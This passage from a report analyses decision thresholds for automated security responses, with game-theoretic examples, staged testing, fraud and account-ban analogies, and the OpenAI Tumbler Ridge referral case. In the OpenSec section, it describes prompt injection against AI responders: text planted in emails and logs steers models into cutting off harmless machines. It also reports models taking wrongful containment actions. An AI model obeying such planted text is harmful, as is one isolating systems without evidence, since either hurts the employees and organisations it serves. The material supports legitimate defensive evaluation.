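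These figures assume that the fake alarms affect typical employees. An attacker would pick the payroll clerk on payday, when the isolation threshold for that laptop rises from 6.7% to 42%. The 13% threshold for a vendor that can't tell its customers apart is right only if mistakes affect customers at random. An attacker who knew the customers would choose the one a mistake would hurt most, whose threshold is 88.9%. When an attacker can fake the evidence, a company should therefore base its threshold on the most costly mistake the attacker could cause.

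A record of high precision is also less reassuring when attackers are trying to cause false positives. Suppose Defender meets Microsoft's 99% standard because 990 of the 1,000 machines it isolates are compromised. If attackers then trick it into isolating another 200 harmless machines, precision falls to 82.5%, even though the detector hasn't changed.

Precision could also stay at 99% while the harm increases. If an intruder is active on an account and wants the software to disable it, an investigator would probably count the action as correct, even though it gave the attacker what they wanted.

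### A game between the company and the attacker

A company can allow for this by treating the decision as a game, in which each side chooses with the other's options in mind. Suppose the software can disable suspect accounts by itself or ask an analyst first. The attacker can break in to steal data or provoke a lockout. These are the company's losses, in thousands of dollars:

| Company's choice | Attacker breaks in | Attacker provokes a lockout |
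|---|---:|---:|
| Disable accounts automatically | 10 | 60 |
| Ask an analyst first | 40 | 5 |

The game is zero-sum, so the attacker gains whatever the company loses. If the company always automates, the attacker provokes lockouts and the company loses 60. If it always asks an analyst, the attacker breaks in and the company loses 40.

The company can do better by mixing the two. Let x be the share of cases in which the software acts alone. A break-in then costs 10x + 40(1 − x) on average, or 40 − 30x. A provoked lockout costs 60x + 5(1 − x), or 5 + 55x. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the company should make them equal:

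40 − 30x = 5 + 55x

This gives x = 35/85, or about 41%, and an average loss of about 27.6 whatever the attacker does. The software has to choose at random for this to work. If it acted alone only at night, say, the attacker would provoke lockouts at night and break in during the day.

Few companies would want to explain to an auditor that their software decides at random whether to disable an account. A company can avoid this by exempting its key accounts from automatic disablement. If that cuts the loss from a provoked lockout from 60 to 8, the company can automate every case. The attacker's best option is then to break in, and the company loses 10.

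A stricter threshold helps less when the attacker can imitate a real intrusion well. In the table below, the software refers a case to an analyst whenever the evidence falls short of the stricter threshold.

| Change | Break-in, if automated | Lockout, if automated | Share to automate | Average loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10 | 60 | 41% | 27.6 |
| Threshold refers half of break-ins and no provoked alarms | 25 | 60 | 50% | 32.5 |
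| Threshold refers half of both | 25 | 32.5 | 82% | 27.6 |
| Threshold refers 20% of break-ins and 80% of provoked alarms | 16 | 16 | 100% | 16 |
| Protect key accounts | 10 | 8 | 100% | 10 |

The stricter threshold helps only when faked evidence is less convincing than evidence of a real break-in. If it sends faked and real break-ins to human review equally often, the company could do just as well by automating less. If the attacker can always produce evidence strong enough to pass, the threshold makes the company worse off, because it delays the response only to real break-ins. Protecting key accounts is a defense that doesn't depend on how convincing the fakes are.

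Protection also has a drawback, because an intruder who steals a protected account keeps it until an analyst acts. If that raised the average loss from a break-in the software handles from 10 to 14, the average loss under full automation would be 14, still about half the original 27.6. Faster analysts would also help. If they cut the loss from a break-in they handle from 40 to 20, the average loss would fall to 17.7, with the software acting alone in 23% of cases.

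The zero-sum assumption is pessimistic because some attackers, such as a thief who wants to sell data, gain nothing from a lockout, though an extortionist or a competitor might. Even without any protected accounts, full automation loses less on average than asking an analyst every time if fewer than about 35% of attackers would provoke lockouts. At 5%, it loses 12.5 on average, compared with 38.25 for always asking. A company that has never seen a provoked lockout can reasonably automate on those figures, but the share could rise once attackers learn that the method works. The 41% mixture limits the average loss to 27.6 whatever attackers want.

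### Setting a threshold that the attacker knows

*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) studies an attacker who knows the company's threshold and attacks at the worst moment for the company. The detector adds up evidence over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. A higher limit means fewer false alarms but a longer delay before it detects an attack. The company's loss is the cost of investigating false alarms plus the damage the attacker does before detection.

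The first of two approaches uses one threshold all day. For each possible detection delay, it finds the attack start time that would cause the most damage, then picks the delay with the lowest total loss.

The second method lets the threshold change during the day. It first sets a limit on the damage that any attack could do before detection, then finds the lowest-cost schedule of thresholds that keeps every possible attack within that limit. The cost of a schedule includes false alarms and a charge for each change of threshold. The method repeats this for every possible damage limit and picks the one with the lowest sum of damage and cost, so nobody has to choose the limit in advance.

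Their example is a water network where false sensor readings do more damage when demand is high. When a false alarm costs 8 units, the best fixed threshold detects an attack after six hours. The worst attack does 99 units of damage, and the total loss is 181.86. When each threshold change adds a charge of 10 units, the best varying threshold allows long detection delays while demand is low, then detects attacks within one to three hours. The worst attack does 39 units of damage, and the total loss falls by about 24%, to 138.88.

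Most of that gain comes from limiting the damage, while the cost of false alarms and threshold changes rises from about 83 units to 100. If each threshold change costs 45 units or more, the best schedule is a single fixed threshold.

The same reasoning would lower the threshold for the payroll clerk's laptop on payday, if an intruder could steal the most money then. The earlier calculation raised it because an interruption does the most harm that day. Ghafouri and colleagues hold the cost of a false alarm constant, so this conflict doesn't arise in their model. A company would have to estimate the cost of a missed intrusion and the cost of a false alarm on payday, and compare them.

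The attacker in Ghafouri and colleagues' model also chooses only when to attack and never tries to cause a false alarm. An attacker who wanted to cause one could use a known threshold schedule to work out when the software is easiest to set off. The researchers suggest randomised thresholds as future work. These would make the timing harder to exploit, for the same reason that the company in the game above has to act at random.

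### When the threshold changes the number of attacks

Earlier sections treated the base rate as something the company could measure but not control. *Optimal Design of Information Technology Security Architecture* (Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Mishra, 2002) models hackers who consider how likely they are to be caught when deciding whether to attack. In this model, the base rate depends partly on the company's own detector.

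Suppose a hacker gains 10 points from breaking in and loses 50 if an investigation finds the intrusion. The detector raises an alarm for 80% of intrusions. If analysts investigate a quarter of the alarms, they catch 20% of hackers, and the expected penalty of 10 cancels the gain. But if the detector flags fewer than 20% of intrusions, hacking is profitable even when analysts investigate every alarm. The company then also has to check some users who triggered no alarm.

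The quality of the detector can have a large effect on the number of attacks. Suppose an undetected intrusion costs the company $2,000, and an investigation costs $100 and recovers $1,000 if it finds one. Investigating a group of users saves money if more than 10% of them are hackers. Without a detector, hacking settles at 10% of users. If it rose above that, the company would investigate everyone and hacking would no longer be worthwhile. If it fell below, the company would investigate nobody and more people would hack. At 10%, the company loses an average of $200 per user.

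If the company adds a detector that detects 80% of intrusions and has a false-positive rate of 5%, the 10% becomes the share of hackers among users who raise an alarm. Only about 0.7% of all users then hack, and the average loss falls to about $14. If the detector has the same false-positive rate but detects only 15% of intrusions, the 10% becomes the share of hackers among users who raise no alarm. Hacking then rises to 11% of all users and the average loss rises to about $210, which leaves the company worse off than if it had no detector.

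These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches the main result of *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (2005), by the same three researchers. A detector is worth having only if its detection rate is above a critical value, which depends on what hackers gain and risk. The benefit comes from deterring hackers through better detection. A company that sets its detector optimally for the hackers it faces is never worse off for having it.

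*Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) extends the model to a company that also has a firewall, which blocks unwanted outside traffic. With poor settings, the two products together can be worse than one, even if each is useful on its own. The paper also cites a 2004 comparison in which game theory produced better detector settings than decision analysis, the kind of calculation behind the threshold formula.

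That advantage depends on hackers knowing how well the company detects intrusions and adjusting to it. Someone who sends the same malicious attachment to a million people doesn't adjust to one company's settings, so the ordinary formula may be close enough for the employee's laptop. The game better fits an insider who knows how often analysts follow up on alarms.

In all these models, the attacker wants to avoid an alarm. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu assume that an alarm only leads to an investigation, and note that many commercial products at the time didn't act on their own because they raised too many false positives. Once software can disable accounts by itself, an alarm can benefit the attacker. A more sensitive detector may then encourage one kind of attack while deterring another.

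### Evidence that is hard to fake

Failed logins are weak grounds for locking someone's account because anyone can produce them without controlling the account. A company can instead require evidence that an attacker could create only by taking over the account or machine that the response would affect. Someone who wanted to lock out 18 employees would then have to compromise 18 accounts first, and disabling those accounts would be the right response.

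Decoy accounts can provide such evidence. A decoy looks like a real account, but nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. Security Boulevard's *Why Most ITDR Automation Strategies Either Fail Silently—or Break the Business* recommends decoys and honeytokens, which are fake passwords or keys left for an intruder to find. It claims that they produce almost no false positives and can safely trigger stronger automatic responses than unusual behaviour can. The trade-press article gives no data for this.

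The claim is plausible for accidental alarms. Suppose that on a given day, intruders touch a decoy from 20% of compromised laptops, and harmless activity touches a decoy from one laptop in a million. If one laptop in 10,000 is compromised, a touch raises the probability of compromise to about 95%, which is high enough to justify disabling the account as well as isolating the laptop. But the decoy would miss four in five compromised laptops that day, so the company couldn't rely on it alone.

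The one-in-a-million figure is also easy to invalidate. A new inventory program that checks every account, including decoys, could trigger alarms from every laptop it runs on. A decoy also does little to prevent provoked alarms if an attacker can touch it without controlling the account that the software will disable. For instance, a failed login to a decoy from a shared office computer doesn't show that the last employee to use the computer tried the password. The software should act only against what the evidence shows the attacker controls.

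An attacker who recognises a decoy can avoid it, or trigger it on purpose from an account they have already stolen. If they trigger it, the company loses access to an account that the attacker controlled. That is usually worthwhile, unless the account runs something like the payroll system and the attacker wanted to stop it. The software therefore still needs a limit on what it may do to accounts that many people depend on, however strong the evidence that they are compromised.

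Security Boulevard also recommends starting with milder actions, such as making a user sign in again or give stronger proof of identity. An employee can pass such a check in a minute, so an attacker gains little by provoking one. If automatic checks replaced automatic disablement in the game above, and the company lost 15 to a break-in and 2 to a provoked check, it should automate every case. It would then lose 15, slightly more than with protected accounts but much less than 27.6. The 15 assumes that the check stops most intruders, which would be too optimistic if the intruders had also stolen whatever the employee uses to prove their identity.

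## Testing a response policy before and after it goes live

A company that uses an extra identity check to stop intruders has to guess how many the check will stop, and most response policies contain several guesses like this. The company can test them in stages. First it replays past cases, then it runs the software in audit mode, which records what the software would have done without acting. After that it lets the software act one response tier at a time and reviews every action that staff reverse.

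The company needs four measures for each tier, and no single stage supplies all of them:

| Measure | Replay | Audit mode | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful actions a day | Yes, for past activity | Yes | Yes |
| Time to contain an attack | Time to decide only | Time to decide only | Yes |
| Time to reverse a mistake | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks missed | Known attacks only | Only if someone finds them another way | Only if someone finds them another way |

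A single total of wrongful actions across all tiers would not show how much they cost. At the prices in the worked example, ten wrongful actions a day cost $2,000 if they are quarantines and $100,000 if they are lockouts.

### Replaying past cases

In a replay, the software receives old records in the order they arrived, and the company compares the software's decisions with what investigators later found. The software must not see anything the security team learned only afterwards. Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026) adopt this rule in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*, for a planned test of AI systems modelled on the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The AI systems will get only the kinds of records a real security team would have had, including late and mistaken alerts. One of the five tasks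 is to recommend containment, and the score will depend on the result, not on how the system reached it.

The company should set its thresholds on one group of cases and test them on another. Canale did this with ten simulated worlds, using three to choose thresholds that allowed at most ten false positives a day. In the other seven, the methods that combine signals mostly averaged between 8.7 and 11 a day, but the better ones each exceeded ten in two to four of the seven worlds. A company with analysts for exactly ten false positives a day would often have been short of staff.

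The test also needs to include types of attack that the rules were not tuned on. Canale's recommended system found 88% of attacks of the types its rules were tuned on, but only 17% of attacks of other types. A company that replays only the attacks it used to write its rules will see a detection rate of around 88%.

If a language model makes the decision, the company should replay each case several times. In Canale's tests, Gemini 4 could give different verdicts on the same alert even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

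Replaying the records of an old break-in cannot show what the attacker would have done after the software acted. In the records, the attacker carries on to the next machine even if the software would have isolated the first one. Testing how an attacker would react requires one who can respond, which usually means running a simulation.

### Language models as responders

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four language models in simulated break-ins. The attacker sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to send it out. The model has 15 steps to stop the attack, and at each step it can search logs, read an email or alert, isolate a computer, block a web domain, reset a user's account or submit a report. Only its actions count towards the containment score, so a good report can't make up for isolating the wrong machine.

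Each model played 40 episodes. The counts below follow from the percentages Barnes reports:

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong, as a share of episodes with any | Average step of first containment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 10.6 |

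Barnes uses "false positive rate" to mean the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment, which ranged from 45% to 82.5%. This differs from the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, and an episode with one wrong containment counts the same as an episode with five. The ratio of wrong to correct containments was about 0.43 for every model, or roughly three wrong for every seven correct.

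The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also acted against harmless machines, domains or users. Only 38% to 54% of containments came after the model had fetched trusted evidence about the target. Barnes concludes that the models can detect attacks but lack restraint.

Barnes rates Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partially calibrated, meaning that it is better at judging when to act. The table only weakly supports this. Sonnet made wrong containments in fewer episodes mainly because it acted in fewer, and in 15 of the 40 episodes it contained nothing while a real attack was under way. It made a mistake in 72% of the episodes in which it acted, compared with 83% for GPT-5.2, but the samples are too small to establish that difference.

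Even the headline figures are imprecise, since a measured 45% over 40 independent episodes is compatible with a true rate between about 31% and 60%. The episodes may not all be independent, because Barnes describes 40 scenarios at the tested difficulty in one place and 20 in another. Every episode contained an attack, so the results don't show how often a model would isolate someone when there is no attack. All four developers have since released newer models, so these percentages aren't a reliable guide to current products.

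OpenSec also tests whether an attacker can steer the responder by planting text in the emails and logs it reads. Barnes counts a violation when the model issues a command containing something that appeared only in the planted text, such as a domain name. Crude orders to ignore instructions worked in 0% to 7% of cases, and complex or multilingual ones in 0% to 10%. Text written to fit the incident worked in 15% to 25%. Sonnet, which investigated longest before acting, still followed such text in 20% of cases. An attacker may therefore only need to mention a harmless machine in a plausible email to get it cut off.

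### Faster containment, fewer attacks contained

Canale compared automatic containment with human review on 73 simulated attacks over a day and a half. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under the other, a language model reviewed the alerts first. If the model judged an alert malicious with at least 80% confidence, the software immediately isolated the machine or account. If the model judged an alert benign, the software closed it. A person reviewed the rest.

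| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic at 80% confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

The detection stage raised alerts for only 39 of the attacks, and the reviewers contained most of those. But Canale modelled the reviewers only as a delay, drawn from a distribution of working hours, so they never misjudged an alert, although about 43% of the alerts were false. Real analysts would do worse, but they would have to miss nearly half of the attacks that the simulated reviewers contained before automation performed better.

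At the dollar values used for the laptop, people saved $375,000 by containing 15 additional attacks. Automation contained its 17 attacks about 20 minutes sooner each, which saves roughly $56,000 if an attacker does $10,000 of damage an hour. It also saved about $4,000 of analysts' time.

Canale attributes the missed attacks to alerts that the model closed. Closing an alert carries its own risk, and the company can automate isolation without automating closure. It could let the software isolate when it confidently judges an alert malicious, and send every other alert to an analyst. This would require about 60 reviews a day, costing $2,100, and should keep most of the speed. The response experiment didn't test this combination.

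The stricter 95% cut-off discussed earlier reduced wrongful actions from 2 a day to 1.3, or from three to two over a day and a half. The earlier estimate of when the stricter cut-off is worthwhile therefore depends on a single wrongful action. Three wrongful actions out of 24 are compatible with a true error rate from about 4% to 31%.

### How penalties shape a learned responder

Some responders learn by trial and error, gaining points for good decisions and losing them for bad ones. The points set how much each outcome counts, and the threshold formula shows what behaviour they encourage.

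In OpenSec, a correct containment earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.5. A model that maximised its score would therefore act whenever the probability of being correct was above 0.5/1.5, or 33%, whether it was isolating a computer or resetting an account. In the worked example, the threshold is 6.7% for isolating the computer and 57% for disabling the account. OpenSec also caps the penalty for each category of mistake, so further mistakes of that kind lose no points once a model reaches the cap.

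The scoring has no penalty for letting the attack continue, though Barnes plans to add one in a later stage of training. A model that fails to act gives up the 1 point, which for a single decision works like a 1-point penalty, but the loss is the same whether the attacker reaches the payroll server or nothing of value. The scores are also a poor guide to safety. DeepSeek 3.2 had the highest score, 3.45, with wrong containments in 65% of its episodes, while Sonnet had the fewest such episodes and the lowest score, 2.37. Barnes warns against using the total score alone to decide whether to deploy a model.

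Sahay, Eapen and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting*, varied the penalties directly. Their software looks at five minutes of network traffic at a time and either contains it or lets it through. One version lost more points for missed attacks, and another lost more for false positives. A third had moderate penalties for both, and a fourth added random noise to a similar balanced scheme. On simulated port scans and traffic floods, they got these results:

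| Penalties | Precision | Share of malicious traffic caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Heavier for missed attacks | 63.6% | 99.8% |
| Heavier for false positives | 97.6% | 49.5% |
| Moderate for both | 64.5% | 99.8% |
| Balanced, with noise | 92.6% | 69.6% |

For every 100 malicious periods, the first version catches about 50 more than the second and makes about 56 more mistakes. If the action is isolating a laptop, those catches are worth about $1.26 million and the mistakes cost $100,000, so the first version is better. If the action is disabling an account, the catches are worth about $300,000 and the mistakes cost $450,000, so the second is better. A company would therefore need to train the two tiers with different penalties, or use one calibrated score with two thresholds. If attacks were more than about 12 times rarer than in the simulation, the second version would be better for isolation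 too.

A penalty doesn't always have the expected effect. Sahay and colleagues report that, on a public dataset from a security competition, the version with the heavier penalty for false positives caught the largest share of attacks, 87.3%. It also had the highest average regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score. But scoring differs between versions, so a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions.

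Canale found a similar problem with a small language model that decides whether to close alerts. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point, and sending it to an analyst earned nothing. Closing a real attack lost 1 point, and sending it to an analyst earned 0.5. If p is the probability of an attack, closing the alert earns 1 − 2p on average and sending it on earns 0.5p, leaving aside separate points for citing evidence. Closing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 40%, whereas in the worked example an alert is worth an analyst's time whenever p is above 0.05%.

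Before this training, the model closed 36% of the alerts about real attacks of types it had never seen. After four training runs with these points, it closed between 57% and 86%. Canale then raised the penalty for closing an attack to 5 points, which should have lowered the 40% to about 15%. The share of attacks it wrongly closed fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in another.

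Part of the reason is the training method, which compares eight answers to the same alert and rescales the differences between their scores. If the eight contain only closures and referrals to an analyst, a closure gets the same rescaled score whether the penalty is 1 or 5. Canale can't confirm that the points caused the closures, because the model reported 90% confidence in every answer. A second round of ordinary training on labelled examples worked much better and cut wrongful closures from 36% to 13%.

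Training with false alarms can also make a responder more careful. Nyberg and colleagues trained two versions of the same defender, one of them with false alarms and missed signals at a rate of 1% each. That version, the cautious defender described earlier, lost an average of 5,812 points against the attacker heading for the payroll server, twice the loss from doing nothing. The other version lost 13,205.

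### What simulations leave out

Against a second attacker, which explored the network more widely, doing nothing lost 10,875 points and the more careful defender lost 8,597. The automated defender was therefore worth having against this attacker but not the first. A company rarely knows which kind of attacker it will face, and a real intruder may behave like neither.

Simulations also contain far too many attacks. Canale's simulation had 49 attacks a day in an organisation of 200 people, which helps explain why 14 of the software's 16 daily actions were correct. If that organisation had one attack a week and nothing else changed, the software would take about 49 mistaken actions for each correct one.

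An unrealistic simulation could make a responder look more restrained than it would be in a company. While developing OpenSec, Barnes noticed that models were less likely to contain anything when the evidence lacked realistic information about its source.

Nyberg and colleagues describe faults that could easily have led to false conclusions. For several rounds, their simulated attacker wasn't working properly, and they credited the defenders with stopping it. They discovered the fault only when they compared the results with those of a defender that did nothing. Afterwards they began each day with an undefended run to check that the attacker could still succeed. A company should include a do-nothing policy in its own tests for the same reason.

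None of these simulations measured how employees react to losing their computers or whether analysts stop trusting the software. The five people who defended Nyberg and colleagues' network did far better than the automated defenders, but they worked on one task for two hours. Their results don't show how carefully they would handle the same alerts after six months.

### Running in audit mode

Audit mode tests the policy on the company's own staff, programs and habits. The software records each action it would have taken, with the score and the evidence, while analysts handle the alarms as before. Analysts should judge each alarm before they see what the software would have done. Otherwise they may just agree with it, and the company will count the software's mistakes as successes.

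The audit needs to include unusual days. A thirty-day audit will probably cover a payday and a round of software updates, but not the preparation of the annual accounts or the running of a rarely used recovery program.

A longer audit also delays the benefit of automation. At the company with 10,000 laptops, the detector raises about 12.5 false alarms and 0.9 real ones a day. At the earlier prices, isolating laptops first instead of waiting half an hour for a review saves about $2,600 a day, so a 30-day audit forgoes about $79,000 in savings.

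That expense is justified if the audit has at least a 0.4% chance of revealing a rule that would isolate every laptop and cost the company $20 million. If the company already caps automatic isolation at 50 laptops, the same fault would cost only $100,000, and the chance would have to be at least 79%. A company with a cap can therefore run a shorter audit, as long as it lasts long enough to measure the ordinary error rate.

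### Releasing one tier at a time

The company can begin with quarantine, where mistakes do the least harm, then add isolation and finally account disablement. Before each step, it checks that the software's precision at that tier is clearly above the threshold. Showing this usually takes far fewer cases than showing 99% precision. If 10 of the first 50 isolations involve compromised laptops, the true share is probably between 11% and 33%, well above the 6.7% that isolation requires. If 40 of the first 50 account disablements are correct, the true share is probably between 67% and 89%, above the required 57%. The company still has to check the weakest cases separately.

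The company can learn more by choosing at random between two responses when a case is close to a threshold. At a 2.9% probability of compromise, isolating first and asking first have about the same expected cost, so choosing at random adds almost nothing to that cost. After a few hundred cases, the company can compare how long employees in each group lost access. Differences in attack damage will take much longer to measure, since only about one case in 34 is an attack.

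Time to contain should run until the laptop confirms that it is isolated. Nyberg and colleagues assumed that a defensive action took effect when the software sent the command, but some commands failed, for example because a queue was full. A company that made the same assumption could record a fast response to an attack that was still spreading.

Every reversal needs a short review of what triggered the action, how long the interruption lasted and who was waiting, so that the price table can be updated. If mistaken isolations last eight hours on average instead of the assumed five, the added cost rises from $1,800 to $2,700 and the threshold from 6.7% to 9.7%.

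Counting reversals can overstate the number of mistakes, because an analyst also reverses a correct lockout once the employee has a new password. It can also miss mistakes that people work around, since these never appear in the records. Nyberg and colleagues at first allowed their simulated staff to switch machines on, and the staff kept restarting computers that the defender had shut down. Real employees might do the same, or borrow a colleague's laptop, without telling anyone.

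The company should also watch the daily number of alarms after release. Canale tested a malware classifier with a threshold meant to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The actual rate was 0.35% in one later month and 0.62% in another, although the classifier still ranked files almost as well as before. The company can detect this kind of change from a rise in alarms before investigators finish labelling the cases.

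### Missed attacks and claims of 99%

The company has a record of harmful automated actions because they were reversed, but it has no similar record of attacks the software ignored. When the software closes an alert, nobody investigates, and the case is recorded as harmless even if it was a real attack. Using those records to train the software trains it to dismiss similar attacks.

One way to catch attacks that the software wrongly dismisses is to have an analyst review a random sample of closed alerts. Suppose the software closes 60 alerts a day and one in 200 is a real attack. Reviewing a tenth of them costs $210 a day and finds a missed attack about once every 33 days. Each attack found represents about ten that were missed, so even a few indicate a serious problem.

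Sampling closed alerts can't find attacks that never raised one. To test for such misses, the company can stage its own attacks, which it knows the software should detect. Canale suggests replaying simulated attacks every night and looking for a drop in the detection rate. This catches a broken sensor or a bad update, but it doesn't show how the software would handle a method nobody thought to simulate.

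A clean record is also weak evidence when the test is small. In Canale's recommended system, the language model decided how to handle 25 detected attacks in three simulated worlds and lost none of them. Zero losses in 25 cases is compatible with a true loss rate as high as 11%, and the model lost four attacks in three further worlds.

The same arithmetic applies to precision. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of its automated actions are correct, a company needs 299 actions in a row without a mistake. With one mistake it needs 473 actions in total, and with two it needs 628. A company that has five compromises a year and catches 90% of them would need about 66 years to collect 299 correct isolations. A vendor can collect them much faster by combining its customers' cases, but the result describes the average customer. Investigators also have to judge the cases accurately. If they mistake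 half of the harmless cases for attacks, software that is right 98% of the time will appear to meet the 99% standard.

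## The same decision in payment fraud, account bans and AI agents

Banks can test their fraud software much sooner because they see far more cases. Probabl's 284,807 card payments came from just two days. The bank has to decide whether to refuse each one, which is the same kind of decision as whether to isolate a laptop. Online platforms face a similar choice when they ban accounts, as do AI developers when they stop an AI agent. The threshold formula applies to all three, but they differ in who is harmed by a mistake and whether anyone can reverse it.

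### One threshold for each payment

As in Elkan's card example, the threshold falls as the payment grows. Probabl assumes that refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank the 2% commission it would have earned, plus €10 for customer support and the chance that the customer leaves. It assumes that accepting a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, plus €20 for the investigation, customer support and damage to its reputation.

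For a €10 payment, a mistaken refusal costs €10.20 and a correct one saves €30, so the threshold is 25%. For a €1,000 payment, a mistaken refusal costs €30 and a correct one saves €1,020, so the threshold is 2.9%. If each payment has a 5% chance of being fraudulent, the bank should accept the small one and refuse the large one.

The €10 is the least certain of these figures. If wrongly refusing a customer costs the bank €50 instead, the threshold rises to 6.4% for the large payment and 63% for the small one.

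Varying the threshold from payment to payment added little in Probabl's test. With corrected scores, it earned €238,588, only €260 more than using a 19% cut-off for every payment. The two policies can give different decisions only on payments with scores between 2% and 33%, and there were apparently few of those. Accepting every payment would have earned €216,525, and knowing exactly which were fraudulent would have earned €251,032. Better detection could therefore still add more than €12,000, far more than adjusting the thresholds further.

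A bank can also ask the customer to confirm a payment. Suppose this costs €1 if the customer is honest and stops 90% of frauds:

| Payment | Refuse, if the bank can't ask | Ask the customer | Refuse, if the bank can ask |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| €10 | 25% | 3.6% | 75% |
| €1,000 | 2.9% | 0.11% | 22% |

When a bank asks customers to confirm a suspicious payment, it avoids refusing most of the honest ones, just as a quick review saves employees from a long isolation. The bank can rarely ask an analyst first because it has only seconds to decide.

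### When the more accurate detector saves less

Stolfo, Fan and colleagues (2000), in *Cost-based Modeling for Fraud and Intrusion Detection*, describe JAM, a Columbia University project that combined fraud detectors from two American banks, Chase and First Union. They assume that investigating a payment costs a fixed overhead and that missing a fraud costs the amount of the payment. With an overhead of $90, one of the values they tested, a $100 payment is worth investigating only if the probability of fraud is above 90%, and a $3,000 payment only if it is above 3%.

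On Chase's payments, the detectors produced these results:

| Detector | Accuracy | Savings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chase's commercial system, at its best setting | 85.7% | $682,000 |
| Best single detector | 88.8% | $840,000 |
| 50 Chase detectors combined | 89.6% | $818,000 |
| 110 detectors from both banks | 89.7% | $800,000 |
| 63 detectors from both banks | 89.7% | $877,000 |

The last two detectors were equally accurate, but one saved $77,000 more. Stolfo and colleagues attribute this to ordinary training, which optimizes for accuracy and ignores the size of each fraud. The difference was smaller at First Union, where the more accurate detectors mostly also saved more.

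The dollar savings are a weaker guide to a bank's ordinary traffic, because one in five of the Chase records was fraudulent and false alarms therefore cost little. The model also counts only the cost of the bank's own investigation, so the total doesn't change when a false alarm leaves a customer unable to pay for a hotel room.

If thieves learn a cut-off based on the amount, they know how much they can safely steal. Stolfo and colleagues say that banks keep the overhead secret for this reason, and they suggest changing it from time to time. In their example, car insurers approve every claim for a broken windscreen because investigating would cost too much, and fraudsters bill them for repairs that never happened. But lowering the overhead can lose money if the bank then investigates many frauds smaller than the cost of investigating them.

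### Bans that cost the user more than the operator

A bank that declines a legitimate payment risks losing a paying customer, but a free online service may lose almost nothing when it bans an innocent user, even though the user loses years of messages and photos.

In 2022 Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported that a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's infection because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone backed the pictures up to Google, whose software flagged them as child abuse. Google disabled his account, and he lost his email, his photos and his phone number, which Google also supplied. The police investigated and concluded that no crime had occurred, but the investigator struggled to tell him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Google still refused to restore the account.

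Suppose a mistaken ban costs the operator $5 and the user $500. A correct ban saves the operator $45 and saves other people $500 in fraud or harassment. As with the critical server, the threshold depends on whose losses count:

| Losses counted | Mistaken ban costs | Correct ban saves | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Operator only | $5 | $45 | 10% |
| Operator and banned user | $505 | $45 | 92% |
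| Everyone | $505 | $545 | 48% |
| Everyone, if appeals quickly reverse 3 in 10 mistakes | $370 | $545 | 40% |
| Everyone, if appeals quickly reverse every mistake | $55 | $545 | 9% |

An operator that counts only its own losses bans people at 10%, when it should wait for 48%. The last two rows assume that a quick reversal cuts the user's loss to $50. If every wrongly banned user got the account back that quickly, the operator's 10% would be about right. A low threshold is therefore much easier to defend on a service with a working appeal process.

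The EU's Digital Services Act requires such a process. Article 17 requires a service that suspends an account to tell the user which facts and which rule it relied on, what part software played, and how to contest the decision. Article 20 requires online platforms, except small ones, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. Software can't decide those complaints alone; qualified staff must supervise the decisions. The platform must promptly reverse a suspension if the complaint shows it was unjustified.

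The Act doesn't set a threshold, but it can raise the one an operator chooses. If every wrongly banned user complains and each complaint costs $20 to handle, a wrongful ban costs the operator $25 and its own threshold rises from 10% to 36%. The father in San Francisco appealed and lost, so the right to complain helps only if the reviewer is willing to overrule the software.

### Referral to the police

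An operator can also report a user to the police. That is harder to reverse than a ban, because the operator can't undo a police visit the way it can restore an account.

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, faced this decision in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), a vice-president of OpenAI, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company's software had detected an account and sent it to human reviewers. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then discovered that the shooter had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

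OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria. Reviewers may now refer a user who hasn't mentioned a target, a weapon or a time, and O'Leary says OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess whatever the software flags, and the more serious cases go to a deeper investigation with help from mental health experts. Users can appeal against a ban, but the statement doesn't describe a way to appeal against a referral.

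Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago* reports that local police already knew the shooter, having visited the home several times over mental health concerns and temporarily removed firearms. When BetaKit published *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, OpenAI had not given the contents of the chats to the public or the Canadian government, so outsiders couldn't judge how strong the evidence was.

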